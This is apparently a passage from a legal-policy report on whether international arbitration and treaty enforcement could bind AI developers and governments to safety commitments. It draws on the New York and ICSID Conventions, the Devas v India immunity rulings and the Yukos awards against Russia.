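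Russian courts do enforce some foreign awards. In a later case, the Supreme Court confirmed that Russia's countersanctions do not in themselves prevent enforcement for creditors from states Russia deems unfriendly, according to ALRUD's *Russian countersanctions do not prevent the enforcement of arbitral awards* (2025). Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *What Russian Courts Actually Enforce* also reports that courts granted some applications and refused others between 2024 and early 2026. Still, if a dispute over a few shipments can become a matter of state, a dispute over an advanced AI model certainly can. A Chinese court asked to halt a Chinese developer's training run at an American institute's request would face similar pressure, as would an American court in the reverse case.

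Sanctions also disrupt arbitration before there is an award to enforce. In the survey by White & Case and Queen Mary University of London, 30 percent of those who answered a question on sanctions had moved a case to a different seat because of them, and 25 percent had struggled to find lawyers or arbitrators who could take part.

China has a safeguard against hostile local judges, but it can be slow. Since 1995, a court that wants to refuse a foreign award has had to report its reasons to the high court of its province. If the high court agrees, it must ask the Supreme People's Court, whose opinion the lower court then follows. Courts need no such approval to enforce an award. The arrangement makes refusal harder and keeps the country's courts consistent, and only one of the 203 awards in the Chinese study was refused on public policy grounds. The process is also partly hidden from view,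 since the researchers could find no published opinion from the Supreme People's Court for five of the 17 full or partial refusals.

Another weakness is that a company that expects to lose an arbitration might try to block enforcement by getting a favourable ruling at home first. In the single public policy refusal, a Chinese court had already reached a different conclusion from the arbitrators on the same facts, and the enforcing court held that it could not let the two decisions contradict each other.

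Reported delays vary widely. Norton Rose Fulbright cites averages of 870 days for enforcement and 597 for annulment under the reporting system, from reports it does not name. The later study found that Chinese courts decided 46 percent of cases within 180 days and that only 8 percent took more than 720. The longer averages may cover only the cases that went up to the higher courts. In Russia the average was six months, which is still a long time if the award is meant to keep a dangerous model off the market.

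Arbitration is also expensive. Myburgh and Paniagua cite ICC estimates that its own and the arbitrators' fees come to about $60,000 for a $300,000 claim and more than $700,000 for a $100 million one. Lawyers, experts and travel cost extra. In-house lawyers at GE Oil and Gas told them that a routine court case in most civil law and developing countries seldom cost more than $30,000, and that arbitrating the same dispute would cost five to 30 times as much. A testing institute or charity could struggle to bring a claim against a leading AI developer unless the contract provided the money.

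### Conditions for using the model elsewhere

An attempt to enforce AI commitments in the same way would have to reproduce most of the conditions that help the Convention work in trade:

- **Consent before the dispute.** Somebody has to offer the developer a reason to sign, such as a large contract, insurance or access to computing power.
- **A claimant with the right, the motive and the money to sue.** An unpaid seller usually has at least the first two. Members of the public whom an unsafe model might harm are not normally parties to the contract.
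- **A breach that the tribunal can establish.** Some of the evidence may be in the hands of cloud providers or other outsiders. In the 2025 survey, 46 percent of respondents named tribunals' lack of power over third parties as a major problem in disputes that involve the public interest.
- **Something for a court to act on**, whether assets in a country with reliable courts or, for an order about conduct, the developer's own staff and computers.
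- **Judges who accept the tribunal's findings**, including when their own government would prefer a different result.
- **A developer that still needs the other side**, or needs customers and investors who would care that it had ignored an award.
- **A benefit to the governments whose courts do the enforcing.** In trade, nearly every country has companies that win awards as well as companies that lose them. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so those two countries would be enforcing awards mainly against their own companies, and would need some other reason to keep doing it.

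## Devas against India: state immunity and the wording of treaties

A state that loses an arbitration can often escape a foreign court because of state immunity, the rule that one state's courts may not hear a case against another state, or seize its property, unless an exception applies. Private companies, including AI developers, have no such protection, but a government that broke a promise to limit its own AI programme, or to supervise its companies, would have it. Courts in several countries have recently had to decide whether a state gives up this protection by joining the New York Convention, in a dispute between India and investors in a satellite company called Devas.

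### The cancelled contract

The High Court of Australia recounts the dispute in *CCDM Holdings LLC v The Republic of India* (2026). In 2005, Devas Multimedia agreed to lease part of the radio spectrum on two Indian satellites from Antrix, a company owned by the Indian state. Devas planned to sell broadband and audio-video services across India. In 2011, the Indian government annulled the contract, saying it needed the spectrum for defence, paramilitary forces, railways and other public uses.

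Three of Devas's shareholders were companies from Mauritius, which had an investment treaty with India. The treaty let Mauritian investors take the Indian government to arbitration, and the three companies did so in 2012, with The Hague as the seat. In 2016 the tribunal found that India had failed to treat them fairly and equitably. In 2020 it ordered India to pay them a total of about $111 million, plus interest and costs.

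India's security argument had already cut the investors' compensation by more than half, from about $278 million. The treaty excluded measures "directed to the protection of its essential security interests" from the tribunal's authority. According to the English Court of Appeal in *CC/Devas (Mauritius) Ltd & Others v The Republic of India* (2026), the arbitrators attributed 60 percent of the decision to annul the contract to such interests and awarded compensation only for the other 40 percent. A government accused of breaking an AI treaty would very probably make the same argument. India had to persuade arbitrators, but some treaties let each state judge its own security needs.

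After the award, Indian courts found that Devas's managers had committed fraud and that the contract was void. They could not annul the investors' award, because its seat was in the Netherlands. But an Indian court did annul a separate $562.5 million award that Devas itself had won against Antrix from a tribunal seated in India. In August 2026 an American appeals court upheld the confirmation of that award but told the lower court to examine the effect of the annulment, according to Business Standard's *US court upholds Devas award enforcement against Antrix; claim tops $2 bn* (2026).

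### Two layers of immunity

State immunity has two layers, which correspond to the last two steps of enforcement. Immunity from proceedings prevents a court from hearing a case against a foreign state, including an application to recognise an award. Immunity from execution protects the state's property, and a state can keep it even after losing the first immunity and having the award recognised. *Supreme Court says sovereign immunity no bar to registration of ICSID awards*, by the law firm Penningtons, calls overcoming the first layer "only half the battle", because the creditor must still find property that the second does not protect. In most countries that means property in commercial use, and states have many ways to keep such property from creditors.

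The second layer can also block orders about conduct. Under the UK's State Immunity Act 1978, for example, a court may not issue an injunction against a foreign state without that state's written consent. A tribunal's order to halt a government training run would therefore be harder to enforce in London than an order to pay.

Neither layer of immunity is absolute in most countries. Courts once treated foreign states as immune in almost every case, but many now grant immunity for acts of government and not for commercial acts. China made this change only in 2024. The distinction can be hard to apply when a government interferes with a business deal. An Australian judge held that India's decision to annul the satellite lease was not a commercial transaction, even though leasing satellite capacity looks like ordinary business.

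A government is likewise acting commercially when it rents computing power from a cloud company, but it is acting as a government when it authorises its defence ministry to train a dangerous model. Most of what an AI treaty would regulate is governmental conduct, which immunity protects, so a claimant would usually need to show that the state had agreed to give up its immunity.

### Why joining the Convention was not enough

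The investors applied to enforce their award in Australia in 2021. To show that India had given up its immunity, they relied only on its ratification of the New York Convention. They could have argued that India gave up its immunity by agreeing to arbitrate, but India disputed that agreement, partly by alleging fraud.

A Federal Court judge accepted their argument in 2023. By joining the Convention, India had agreed that every member state "shall" enforce foreign awards. If India could claim immunity, Australia would be unable to meet that obligation. The judge concluded that India had necessarily given up its immunity from the proceedings.

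In April 2026 all seven judges of the High Court of Australia rejected this reasoning. They started from a strong presumption that states keep their immunity, because sovereign states are equals and none may exercise authority over another without its consent. A treaty can remove immunity only if its words make this "clear and unmistakeable", either directly or by necessary implication.

The Convention does not mention state immunity. The judges did not find this surprising, since its drafters wanted as many countries as possible to join and an express waiver would have caused a serious argument. The little on immunity in the negotiating records pointed towards keeping it. In 1955 the UN committee that prepared an early draft said the new treaty should "respect the sovereign rights of States".

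The decisive words were in Article III, which requires states to enforce awards "in accordance with the rules of procedure of the territory" where the winner seeks enforcement. International law classifies state immunity as a procedural rule because it determines whether a court may hear a claim, not whether the claim is justified. Australia had therefore promised to enforce awards subject to its own immunity rules, and India had not given up its immunity by agreeing to that promise.

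The investors lost the same argument in England in June 2026. Their lawyer told the Court of Appeal that "rules of procedure" meant only the rules needed to process an application. But he accepted that the phrase also covered time limits and insolvency law, and he could not offer a sensible definition that included those and left out immunity. Lord Justice Lewison added that if Article III overrode immunity from proceedings, it would seem to override immunity from execution as well. States would then have exposed their property to seizure all over the world by signing a treaty that never mentions immunity.

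These rulings concern only what a state gives up by joining the Convention. A state may still lose its immunity by agreeing to arbitrate a particular dispute. Lewison noted that the question would not normally arise in England, because the UK's immunity law has an exception for states that agree in writing to arbitrate. Australia's exception is narrower, and generally covers an award only if the state would also have lacked immunity in a lawsuit about the underlying transaction.

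Courts elsewhere have been more willing to find a waiver. Palle, in *Sovereign Immunity*, a commentary on the Australian decision, sees a growing split between countries. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Ukraine had waived its immunity by signing the Convention. In 2024 Quebec's Court of Appeal allowed the Devas investors to proceed against India, and Canada's Supreme Court declined to hear India's appeal. The split is probably smaller than Palle suggests, at least for Canada, because the Quebec judges also relied on India's investment treaty and on its participation in the arbitration without reserving its immunity.

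### The reservation that follows a state abroad

Before the case reached the High Court, the Full Court of the Federal Court, an intermediate appeal court, had ruled for India on another ground. India has made the commercial reservation, but Australia, Mauritius and the Netherlands have not. The Full Court held that India's reservation still limited Australia's obligations. It reasoned that because India had promised other members to enforce only commercial awards, they had no duty to enforce other awards against it.

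Any waiver by India could therefore cover only commercial disputes. Nobody had given the court evidence of how Indian law defines "commercial", so the court applied Australian law and found that the dispute was not commercial.

Under the Full Court's reasoning, seeking enforcement in a country without the reservation would not help a claimant against a state that has made it, such as the United States or China. The High Court of Australia did not need to decide whether that reasoning was correct, so another court could reject it, but a government defending an AI claim would rely on it.

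### Spain, Zimbabwe and the ICSID Convention

Five weeks before the Australian decision, the UK Supreme Court found in *The Kingdom of Spain v Infrastructure Services Luxembourg S.À.R.L. and another* (2026) that a different treaty, the ICSID Convention of 1965, did remove immunity from proceedings. That convention covers only disputes between states and foreign investors.

Two European energy companies had won €112 million from Spain, later reduced by €11 million, after it changed its rules on renewable energy. Two agricultural companies had won $124 million from Zimbabwe, plus interest, because it took their land without compensation. Both sets of investors registered their awards in the English High Court, and both states claimed immunity.

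The test was almost the same as Australia's. A treaty must, in effect, express the state's consent "clearly and unequivocally". It need not contain the word "waiver", as long as its words necessarily lead to the conclusion that the state has accepted the court's authority. The judges unanimously held that Article 54 of the ICSID Convention passed this test. The table compares Article 54's wording with the corresponding parts of the New York Convention.

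| Point | New York Convention | ICSID Convention | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | "Each Contracting State shall recognize arbitral awards as binding" | "Each Contracting State shall recognize an award" as binding | Almost none, so the waiver must come from the other words |
| Awards covered | Awards between "persons, whether physical or legal" | Awards "rendered pursuant to this Convention", which always involve a state | A state joining ICSID knows that the duty will apply to awards against states |
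| Obligations enforced | "enforce them", with no limit to money | "enforce the pecuniary obligations imposed by that award" | Only the New York Convention covers orders about conduct |
| Method | "in accordance with the rules of procedure of the territory" | "as if it were a final judgment of a court in that State" | Local procedure includes immunity, while a final judgment means the question of jurisdiction is already settled |
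| Review by the court | "under the conditions laid down in the following articles", including the seven refusal grounds | No review, even on public policy grounds | ICSID leaves a national court much less to decide |
| Immunity | Not mentioned | Article 55 preserves immunity from execution | By preserving only one layer, ICSID implies that the other has gone |

The UK Supreme Court relied heavily on Article 55, which preserves states' immunity from execution. There would have been little point in preserving that immunity separately if states had also kept their immunity from proceedings, because a winner could never have reached the stage at which immunity from execution mattered. The court also relied on the treaty's purpose, which was to encourage investment by protecting investors against governments. Courts in Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia and the United States had already read Article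 54 in the same way.

The Devas investors hoped that the opening words of the two treaties were similar enough to lead to the same result. The English and Australian courts disagreed, mainly because of the words about local procedure. India has never joined the ICSID Convention, so the investors could not use that treaty instead.

An AI treaty that copied the wording of either the ICSID Convention or the New York Convention would leave a gap. ICSID's wording allows a state to be brought before a foreign court, but only to enforce a payment. The New York Convention can cover an order to stop training a model, but it does not by itself bring a state before the court.

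### The American exception

In the United States, the winner of an award usually does not need to show that a state waived its immunity by treaty, because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act has an exception for arbitration. It allows American courts to confirm an award against a foreign state if the award results from an agreement to arbitrate and a treaty such as the New York Convention may govern it. The Convention can therefore help meet a condition of the exception, but the Act, rather than the treaty, removes the immunity.

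States have tried to resist enforcement by disputing the agreement to arbitrate. Spain argues that EU law prevented it from offering arbitration to investors from other EU countries. Russia made a similar challenge to awards for Ukrainian investors whose property it had taken in Crimea. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to review either case. The awards against Spain came to more than $400 million, according to Law360's *Spain Cert Denial Clears A Path, But Creditors Face Hurdles*, and those against Russia to more than $252 million, according to Mealey's *Russia's Petition For Review Of Jurisdiction Over Crimean Arbitration Award Denied* (2026).

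The refusals left in place the approach of the federal appeals court in Washington. Troutman's *After Twin Cert Denials, D.C. Courts Cement Path for Enforcing Arbitral Awards* (2026) explains that this court distinguishes between two objections. A state that argues that no arbitration agreement exists may be able to have the case dismissed at the outset. If it argues only that the agreement does not cover the dispute, it loses its immunity and must raise the argument later as a defence to enforcement. Most states that have signed an investment treaty can make only the second, weaker objection.

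This helps creditors but is not entirely secure, because the Supreme Court does not endorse a decision by declining to review it. *United States Says High Court Need Not Review Intra-EU Arbitration Against Spain* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the US government had told the justices the appeals court's ruling on immunity was "incorrect", but advised them not to take Spain's case because the issue was unlikely to change the result. For now, cases are moving forward. A federal judge in Washington has since entered judgment against Spain for more than €106 million in another energy dispute (Law360, *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*).

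The exception may not cover AI treaties, because it applies only to agreements that a foreign state has made "with or for the benefit of a private party". Investment treaties qualify because they benefit investors. If the United Kingdom and China agreed to arbitrate breaches of a limit on AI training, there might be no private beneficiary, and an American court could find that the exception did not apply. The UK's exception expressly excludes arbitration agreements between states.

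### Rulings between states

The New York Convention may not even cover disputes between two states. The High Court of Australia called this a difficult question and left it open. The Geneva treaties that the Convention replaced did not cover such disputes. In 1958 Yugoslavia proposed limiting the new treaty in the same way, and a majority of delegates agreed, but the proposal fell short of the required two-thirds. Some scholars think the Convention covers states only when they act as private parties would, for example by buying goods. Relying on the Convention to enforce rulings between governments under an AI treaty would therefore be a considerable risk.

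States more often take their disputes to an international court, whose judgments bind them under international law. But a national court may still refuse to enforce those judgments, as the US Supreme Court did in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him that he could ask Mexico's consulate for help, though a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans in this way and had to reconsider their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, and Medellín asked the Supreme Court to enforce the ruling.

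The justices accepted that the ruling bound the United States internationally, but held by six votes to three that it was not law in American courts. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise of future action by the government rather than an instruction to judges. The Charter's remedy for a breach is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The majority also held that the president could not turn the ruling into domestic law without Congress. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

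The majority contrasted the Charter with the ICSID and New York Conventions, which Congress has implemented through statutes requiring American courts to enforce awards. In a separate opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens cited the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as another example of stronger wording. Its Seabed Disputes Chamber hears cases about mining the ocean floor beyond national waters, and member states must enforce the Chamber's decisions "in the same manner as judgments or orders of the highest court" of the country concerned.

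That sentence addresses the problem in *Medellín* because it tells national courts what to do with a decision and leaves little room to treat compliance as a political choice. Unlike ICSID's enforcement rule, it also covers more than money. But it has had little testing. The Chamber's first decision, in 2011, was an advisory opinion, which left nothing to enforce. The United States has not joined the treaty, and many countries that have joined would still need legislation before their judges could apply the provision.

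The seabed system may also be useful to AI negotiators because it deals with companies as well as states. A mining company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a member state. The company or the Authority can take a dispute about the contract to commercial arbitration, but the arbitrators must refer questions about the treaty's meaning to the Chamber. An AI treaty could similarly have arbitrators decide whether a developer had kept its contract and a permanent tribunal decide what states had promised each other. Awards against developers might then be enforceable under the New York Convention, if courts regarded the contracts as commercial.

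### What an AI treaty would have to say

Suppose that a group of states agrees not to train models above a certain size without international inspection. A tribunal can order a state that breaks this promise to stop the training and pay compensation. One member's defence ministry trains a larger model in secret, and the tribunal rules against it. To make the ruling enforceable in other members' courts, the treaty would need to do several things that existing texts do only in part:

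- **Give the tribunal compulsory authority.** Each state should accept in advance that another state, the treaty's inspectorate or a named private body can bring a claim. Otherwise a state could block the case before there was a ruling to enforce.
- **Tell courts to treat the ruling as a domestic judgment.** A suitable sentence would be: "Each party shall recognise a ruling as binding and enforce every obligation in it, including an order to act or to stop acting, as if it were a final judgment of its highest court." This combines ICSID's method with the New York Convention's wider range of remedies. It should not refer to local rules of procedure unless it also excludes immunity from them.
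- **Waive immunity from proceedings by name.** The UK Supreme Court was willing to infer a waiver, but the Devas investors spent years arguing over an inference that failed. One explicit sentence would avoid that dispute. It should apply to claims by states as well as by private parties, since the American and British arbitration exceptions may not help a state.
- **Waive immunity from execution separately.** The treaty should specify which property a claimant may seize. It should also contain written consent to injunctions, or courts in countries such as the United Kingdom could enforce only the payment.
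- **Limit the security exception.** The state in this example would say that its defence ministry was protecting national security. If the treaty let each government decide that question for itself, the tribunal could do little about the programmes that worried the other members most.
- **Prohibit reservations to these clauses.** A state could otherwise accept the treaty and exclude everything that was not commercial, as India did in 1960.

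The treaty would need different provisions for the courts of the state that broke its promise. Foreign state immunity does not apply there, but many countries limit lawsuits against their own governments. The treaty should require each state to pass legislation before its membership takes effect. That legislation should give a particular court jurisdiction, allow the claimant to apply to it, remove the government's domestic immunity and authorise orders against the officials who run the programme. A bare promise to "comply" with rulings would risk the same result as in *Medellín*.

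Domestic enforcement matters more for AI than for investment disputes, because only the authorities in the country where a data centre stands can switch it off. Those authorities would be acting against their own government, which might ignore a court order or ask the legislature to change the law. In the United States, Congress can override a treaty in domestic law by passing a later statute, even though the country remains bound internationally.

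Governments might not agree to all this. Penningtons counts 158 states that have ratified the ICSID Convention, including the United States and China. Those two countries have therefore accepted that foreign courts may recognise certain awards against them, but only for investment disputes and only for money, and they kept whatever immunity their property already had. The treaty described here would require them to accept foreign court orders about their most sensitive technology, and to put some of their property at risk if they disobeyed.

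## Yukos against Russia: how a state avoids paying

A state may still refuse to pay after a court rejects its claim of immunity. In July 2014, arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay just over $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of Yukos, once Russia's largest oil company. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that by March 2026 the shareholders had collected about $1.9 million, largely by selling vodka trademarks.

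### The end of Yukos

The Russian state owned Yukos until two auctions in 1995 and 1996, according to the English High Court's judgment on the awards, *Hulley Enterprises Ltd v. The Russian Federation* (2026). Companies owned by a group of Russian businessmen, including Mikhail Khodorkovsky, won both. About 61 percent of Yukos later passed to three companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man.

In 2003 the authorities arrested Khodorkovsky, a critic of Vladimir Putin, and began issuing Yukos tax demands that eventually came to more than $24 billion, which it could not pay. In December 2004 a newly created company bought Yukos's main production business at auction for $9.37 billion, and the state-owned oil company Rosneft quickly bought that company. After Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, Rosneft and Gazprom, the state gas company, acquired nearly everything else.

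The three shareholders brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy and lets them take a state to arbitration. The tribunal found that Russia had unlawfully expropriated their investment. It also found that Yukos had committed some tax fraud, so it cut the damages by 25 percent.

### Russia's legal objections

Russia's main argument is that it never agreed to arbitrate. It signed the Energy Charter Treaty but did not ratify it. Signatories had to apply the treaty provisionally in the meantime, but only as far as their own constitutions and laws allowed, and Russia says its law did not allow this kind of arbitration.

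Transnational Litigation Blog's *Russia Continues Pressing Sovereignty Claims in the Yukos Award Saga* describes four further objections that Russia raised in the United States. Russia argued that the shareholders were really Russians rather than foreign investors, that their fraud invalidated any agreement to arbitrate, and that the tax questions should first have gone to national tax authorities. It also argued that its relationship with the shareholders was governmental and therefore fell outside the New York Convention, which the United States applies only to commercial relationships under a reservation. An American judge rejected that last argument in 2023 because the relationship had begun with the sale of the company.

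The argument about consent is serious. A Dutch court accepted it in 2016 and annulled the awards, although a higher court reversed that decision. In August 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that American judges must decide whether Russia agreed to arbitrate and may not treat the tribunal's answer as binding (Foley's *Whether Parties Agreed to Arbitrate Is Jurisdictional* explains the ruling).

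Russia has had less success with its allegations of wrongdoing. It told the English court that Khodorkovsky's group had obtained Yukos through bribery, and that the shareholders had hidden documents from the tribunal and paid a witness, the economist Andrei Illarionov, without disclosing it. The judge ruled in March 2026 without deciding whether all of this was true, writing that the Convention can be relied on "by sinners, no less than by saints". According to WilmerHale's *Investor State Award Enforced Despite Bribery Allegation* (2026), the judge held that even if the original purchase was corrupt, that was a matter for the tribunal. The judge also found that paying Illarionov was not wrongful, and was "extremely surprised" that Russia's lawyers had not asked about it at the time. The allegation about hidden documents could at most stop the shareholders from recovering their legal costs.

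### Twelve years in court

The table shows the main steps in the three countries where the shareholders and Russia have fought hardest.

| Period | Netherlands (the seat) | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Russia applies to annul the awards | Shareholders apply to enforce them | Shareholders apply to enforce them |
| 2016 | April: District Court annuls the awards | June: judge pauses the case | A long pause begins |
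| 2020 | February: appeal court restores the awards | Still paused | Still paused |
| 2021–2022 | November 2021: Supreme Court sends one issue, alleged fraud in the arbitration, to another court | October 2022: judge lifts the pause to decide on immunity | April 2022: judge refuses to extend the pause |
| 2023–2024 | February 2024: Amsterdam court rejects the fraud allegation | November 2023: judge rejects immunity | November 2023: judge rejects immunity |
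| 2025 | October: Supreme Court dismisses Russia's last appeal | February: appeal court rejects immunity | August: appeals court orders a fresh decision on immunity |
| 2026 | Closed | March: judge allows enforcement of the damages; Russia appeals | January: Supreme Court declines to step in; October: judge considers another pause |

The Dutch Supreme Court called its 2025 ruling "a definitive end" to the dispute over the awards' validity (AP, 2025), but the shareholders have received roughly one dollar for every $34,000 that Russia owes. In *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'*, Rudnik (2025) put the debt at more than $65 billion with interest and thought the shareholders were unlikely to recover it in full.

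### Challenging the award at the seat

Russia's application to annul the awards took almost eleven years and also delayed the cases abroad. The English judge paused the case in England in 2016 to wait for the Dutch courts, and it did not resume until more than two years after the Dutch appeal court restored the awards.

Russia gained more time by accusing the shareholders of fraud in the arbitration, which it first did on appeal. The appeal court refused to consider the accusation in 2018. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the appeal court should have considered it and sent the point to Amsterdam. Judges there found that Russia should have raised the accusation before the first court and that it failed anyway. Russia appealed again and lost, but this one objection had kept the awards open to challenge for four more years.

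A contract or treaty could limit this tactic by requiring the loser to raise every objection at the start and to put up security while the challenge continues. Some judges have also become less willing to wait. In July 2026, a judge in Washington refused to pause a case over a separate award of about $5 billion to Ukraine's state energy company Naftogaz for assets in Crimea. Russia was still challenging that award in the Netherlands, but the judge noted that the dispute was already more than a decade old, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Stay Ukrainian Oil Company's $5B Award Petition Against Russia* (2026).

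### Claiming immunity in each new country

Immunity gives a state an extra round of litigation before a court considers whether to enforce the award. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, a private company could raise many of Russia's objections too, but would not get this additional chance to argue and appeal them. A state that loses this round can then use much the same arguments to oppose enforcement. Saliman (2026), in *Russia Renews Crimea Award Challenge After Supreme Court Declines Review*, describes Russia doing this in another Crimean case within weeks of losing on immunity.

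England dealt with the question more efficiently than the United States. In 2023 an English judge held that the Dutch courts had already decided that Russia agreed to arbitrate, and that Russia could not reopen the point in England. Even so, the dispute over immunity lasted from October 2022 to February 2025 in England, and it continues in the United States. The Supreme Court declined to hear Russia's appeal in January 2026, as Mealey's reported in *High Court Won’t Review Jurisdiction Over $57B Award Against Russia* (2026). In October the trial judge asked the shareholders why the case should not be paused again until the appeals court decides a parallel one, according to Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*.

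The parallel case is probably that of Yukos Capital, the oil company's former financing arm, which won an award of nearly $5 billion. Hanson (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Hears Russia's Bid To Block $5B Yukos Award* that Russia again denies having made a valid agreement to arbitrate, citing its constitution and statutes. A Russian court has since ruled that the agreement was invalid, which is the kind of evidence a government with a compliant judiciary can produce whenever it needs to. Simson (2026) reported in *DOJ Hints Russian Court Ruling May Not Stop $5B Award* that the US government urged the appeals court to evaluate that ruling closely.

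### Keeping assets out of reach

A state can sell foreign property before a court freezes it, transfer it to a state enterprise, or describe it as serving a public purpose. The creditor then has to trace the property and prove who really owns it. When the American judge refused to extend the pause in 2022, she cited "concerns about asset liquidation" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Those concerns were about sales Russia might make, and much of its property was already hard to seize.

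The clearest example is the oil business itself, which is in Russia and belongs to Rosneft and Gazprom. Both companies are legally separate from the government and were not parties to the arbitration.

The vodka trademarks show how much work it can take to collect on a small asset. A Russian state enterprise managed the rights to 18 brands, including Stolichnaya and Moskovskaya, in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Russia and the enterprise contested the seizure up to the Dutch Supreme Court, which ruled against them in March 2024, according to Loyens & Loeff, the shareholders' lawyers. Bloomberg's *Vodka Brands Seized From Kremlin Prove a Hard Sell* (2022) reported that a first auction in December 2022 attracted only two offers, the higher for €200,000. The brands eventually sold for €1.6 million, according to Rudnik.

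A much larger sum is at Euroclear, a Brussels securities depository that holds most of the Russian central bank assets the EU froze in 2022. The central bank values them at about €200 billion, including lost profits. In February 2026, two of the three shareholders asked a Brussels court for permission to seize Russian assets there that had a commercial purpose. The court refused in March, and their appeal is pending, according to *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Prime. Even if the shareholders win, they may have to compete with Ukraine for the assets. According to Mondaq's *The Yukos Saga Continues*, it is doubtful that frozen Russian assets will ever go to commercial claimants while there are calls to spend them on reparations.

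Other creditors of Russia and its companies have also struggled to collect. Claimants are seeking more than €25 billion in Finland under three sets of awards, including €16.4 billion from Gazprom's export company for the gas it stopped delivering in 2022. Kommersant's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026) reports the Finnish broadcaster Yle's assessment that most of the money probably cannot be collected, because Finland has too little Russian property to seize. Naftogaz, which claims €4.9 billion, has had just over €35 million of property frozen there, mostly real estate.

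Courts in friendlier countries may not help. In July 2026 a court in Kazakhstan reversed its earlier decision to let Naftogaz collect a separate $1.4 billion award from Gazprom, as The Moscow Times reported in *Kazakhstan Court Overturns $1.4Bln Naftogaz Arbitration Award Against Gazprom* (2026).

### Why delay pays

Delay is attractive partly because it costs Russia little. The Yukos awards set interest at the yield on ten-year US government bonds, and the debt grew from $50 billion to $65 billion between January 2015 and October 2025, or about 2.5 percent a year. Few governments in Russia's position could borrow at that rate. Legal fees are trivial compared with a debt of this size.

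A debtor that never intends to pay may not care about the interest rate. In October 2026 the English Court of Appeal ordered Russia to put up nearly £1 million as security if it wanted to continue its appeal. Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* reports that the judges saw a "real risk" that Russia would refuse to pay if it lost. The order put a price on further delay, but the sum is tiny compared with the debt.

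### The 2020 law and UniCredit

The methods above work against an existing award, but in June 2020 Russia also gave its companies a way to stop an arbitration before there is an award. Articles 248.1 and 248.2 of its code of commercial procedure give Russian courts exclusive authority over disputes that involve sanctioned persons or arise from sanctions. A company can avoid an arbitration clause it agreed to by arguing that sanctions obstruct its access to justice abroad. It can also obtain an injunction that bars the other side from pursuing the case in another country and imposes a large penalty if they disobey.

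RusChemAlliance, a Russian company, used this law against the German arm of the bank UniCredit. The bank had issued bonds guaranteeing a contractor's work for RusChemAlliance, and the bonds required any dispute to go to arbitration in Paris. After Russia invaded Ukraine, UniCredit said sanctions prevented it from paying. RusChemAlliance sued in St Petersburg for about €444 million instead of arbitrating, according to Debevoise (2025).

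UniCredit went to the English courts because French courts have no power to order a company to drop a foreign lawsuit. In 2024 the Court of Appeal ordered RusChemAlliance to drop its lawsuit, and the UK Supreme Court agreed. RusChemAlliance then obtained its own order in Russia. According to EAPIL's *UniCredit Saga Ends with Banks Losing Jurisdictional Battle* (2025), that order barred UniCredit from starting or continuing proceedings over the bonds outside Russia, or enforcing any judgment about them elsewhere. It also required UniCredit to do everything it could to cancel the effect of the English order. If UniCredit disobeyed, it would owe RusChemAlliance €250 million.

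UniCredit asked the English judges to withdraw the injunction they had granted it. They did so in February 2025, although they thought the bank had "undoubtedly been coerced into making this application", according to Simmons & Simmons' *Court revokes UniCredit anti-suit injunction on bank’s request*. Wolters Kluwer's *English Court of Appeal Discharges the Anti-Suit Injunction in Favour of UniCredit* attributes the outcome to where each side held assets. UniCredit had assets in Russia that a Russian court could seize, while RusChemAlliance had none in England, so an English judge could do little to punish it for ignoring an order.

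Russia has since used such injunctions in its own defence. KKP's *Russian court recovers EUR7.5 billion penalty for anti-arbitration injunction violation* (December 2025) reported that a Moscow court had imposed a €7.5 billion penalty in a case under the Energy Charter Treaty. The Prosecutor General had sought it from the German investor Wintershall, its lawyers and the arbitrators. People with no property in Russia can probably ignore such an order, but it may discourage lawyers and arbitrators from accepting similar cases.

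A company with less to lose in Russia can still turn to courts elsewhere. In July 2026 an Italian engineering firm won an order barring a subsidiary of the fertiliser producer Eurochem from enforcing a $1.19 billion Russian judgment, according to Law360's *Italian Engineer Wins Order Blocking 'Vexatious' Russian Case*. Whether the subsidiary obeys will again depend on what it owns outside Russia.

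### Has the award achieved anything?

Defenders of the system can point out that no final court ruling in twelve years has accepted Russia's case, and that the awards have no obvious expiry. When a Dutch court approved the trademark seizure in 2022, Tim Osborne, chief executive of the shareholders' holding company, said it opened the way to seizing Russian state property in 168 other countries (Interfax (2022)). On this view, Russia cannot safely own a commercial building or hold a bank deposit in most of the world. Its creditors could also demand repayment in any future settlement that restores its access to Western markets. Rudnik doubts they will recover the full amount, but thinks the final Dutch ruling makes enforcement easier.

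Critics can reply that a powerful state can hold out for decades. Russia arrested Khodorkovsky 23 years ago and still has the oil. The awards also seem to have had little influence on where it kept its most valuable foreign property. Russia still had central bank reserves in Europe when the EU froze them in 2022. In theory, those reserves had been exposed to the Yukos creditors for nearly eight years, though central bank reserves usually enjoy strong immunity.

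The critics have the stronger case so far. The awards may limit where Russia does ordinary business, but sanctions have limited it much more since 2022, and the two effects are hard to separate. The defenders' best hope is a political settlement in which Russia wants something from the countries where its creditors hold enforceable judgments. Such a settlement is still possible, and it would make the awards worth far more than the sums collected to date suggest.

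### A commitment owed by an AI power

Suppose the United States or China promised other countries that it would halt a government training run if inspectors found a specified danger, then broke the promise and lost an arbitration. Foreign courts couldn't reach the data centre. At best, they could seize other government property and hope the financial pressure persuaded the government to stop the run.

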